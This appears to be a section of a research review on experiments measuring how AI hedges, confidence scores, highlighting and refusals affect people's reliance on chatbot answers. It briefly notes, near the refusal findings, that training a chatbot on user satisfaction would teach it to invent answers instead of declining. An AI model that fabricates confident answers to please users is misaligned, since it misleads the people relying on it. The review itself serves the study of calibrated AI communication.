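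Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some objected that a number was vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated it. They also wanted sources, ideally with the relevant passage quoted beside the claim. But one said she probably wouldn't read a source if she was in a hurry, and others had followed a chatbot's links to fake or missing pages.

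### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

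| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges led people to follow fewer wrong answers without making them less accurate when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. The breakdown by whether the AI was right was exploratory, so it is less certain than the overall result.

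The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants probably found the errors by checking, since those who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, these participants were still right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group that saw no hedges. Seeing a few hedges may have made them warier of the system in general.

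Impersonal hedges lowered people's agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts, close to the equal doubt shown in the first table. In the group that saw these hedges, agreement with right answers fell from about 95% without a hedge to 83% with one, and agreement with wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%. Overall accuracy was 70% on hedged questions and 69% on the others.

Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, though the assistant was a poor one that was wrong half the time. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5 with hedges and 3.25 without, and one participant called the AI "very non-committal". A company that tracks how often people return might therefore remove the hedges, even though they made people more accurate.

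### Words and numbers

People can react to wording much more strongly than the screenshot experiment suggests. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A developer who treated "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" as equivalent would get noticeably different behaviour from users. Numbers avoid the ambiguity of such wording, but the interviews show that numbers are ambiguous in other ways.

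Reacting strongly to an AI's signal of certainty is useful only if the signal is accurate. By my calculation from the averages in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high rather than low, but only 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct rather than incorrect.

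*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Participants read messages from a worker who was following instructions to place puzzle pieces, and judged whether the latest move was correct. Hedged messages lowered the average rating of correctness from 77.6 to 56.1 out of 100, while acceptance of correct moves fell only from 79.0% to 73.7%. Participants also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones, but they were still too trusting, since only 36% of the pieces were in the right place. An exploratory "self-hedged" version also lowered the ratings, but without a similar improvement in telling right moves from wrong ones.

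### Highlighted words and doubtful steps

A single confidence figure doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

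Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was nearly the same for right answers (about 83% to 89%) as for wrong ones (52% to 57%). The other displays did not significantly change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own final answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

The diagram of reasoning steps also discouraged checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people shown no uncertainty, and they searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have given people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, people relied on the model's own estimate, which can show high confidence in a wrong answer, instead of checking outside sources.

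The displays used different ways of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scores' quality. Word probabilities are a particularly poor guide to factual errors because they also depend on phrasing. *SpanUQ* (2026), which proposes a method for scoring separate passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. For example, a false birthday would not be highlighted if the model gave the same one every time.

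Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

### When the system declines to answer

A refusal can't mislead anyone about the question it leaves unanswered. It might also signal that the system is selective, so its other answers deserve more trust. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 people, who each saw 18 exchanges that mixed correct answers with hallucinations. The AI never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, depending on the group.

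People were most satisfied with correct answers, then hallucinations, then refusals, although they recognised that the hallucinations were less accurate. They did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it always answered, so refusals did not work as a signal of quality, even when they were infrequent.

Nahar and colleagues also found that giving a reason, such as conflicting information, made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. A user may be satisfied with a false answer without benefiting from it, and a developer who trains a chatbot on satisfaction ratings would teach it to invent an answer when it should decline.

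### Whether people stop noticing hedges

If a chatbot hedges everything, people may soon ignore the hedges. The experiments above mostly lasted a single session, so they don't show how quickly this happens. Kim and colleagues say their experiment could not address repeated use. The results on frequent refusals are consistent with this concern, but they are about satisfaction rather than attention to hedges.

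The usual reply is that hedges are informative only if they are rare and accurate. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges 90 answers, including 18 of the wrong ones, the hedged answers are wrong 20% of the time, the same as the unhedged ones. A user who checks every hedged answer would make 90 checks to find 18 errors. If the chatbot hedges only 20 answers, and 14 of those are wrong, the user would find 14 errors in 20 checks.

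Placing hedges accurately matters more than keeping them rare. If a fifth of a chatbot's answers are wrong and it hedges 20 at random, a user who checks those 20 will find only 4 errors on average. If someone asks only for the birthdays of obscure people, nearly every answer may need a hedge. Hedges should be about as common as doubtful answers, so they should be rare only when the system is usually right.

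Even the accurate version leaves 6 errors among the 80 unhedged answers. As the hedges improve, users have more reason to stop checking the unhedged answers, which makes them less likely to catch those errors.

### Everyday use and experts

Surveys suggest that people want to be told about a chatbot's uncertainty more often than they ask about it. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer, and they more often looked online or reviewed the sources. Of the 1,000 respondents, 947 said they verified some answers, 14 said they verified all of them, and 39 said they verified none.

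Such reports probably overstate how much people check. Kim and colleagues recorded both what participants said and what they clicked. In the three groups with AI, people said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. People with a real symptom might check more carefully than people paid to answer eight questions, or they might be too rushed to. A hedge helped Kim's participants because they had time to search, but a driver who gets an alert just before a crash does not have that time.

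Medical questions are common in these experiments, but the results provide little evidence about doctors. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people in medical jobs, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that most lay people could not answer. Doctors might make better use of a hedge, because they can recognise an implausible dose and know where to look up the right one. A hedge might also lead them to dismiss a correct answer in favour of their own first impression. Only tests with doctors, on decisions like those they make at work, can show which effect is larger.

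Some evidence suggests that programmers make use of stated uncertainty. Warren and colleagues cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) in which highlighting the parts of AI-written code that were likely to need editing helped programmers finish their tasks faster. The programmers could act on those highlights immediately.
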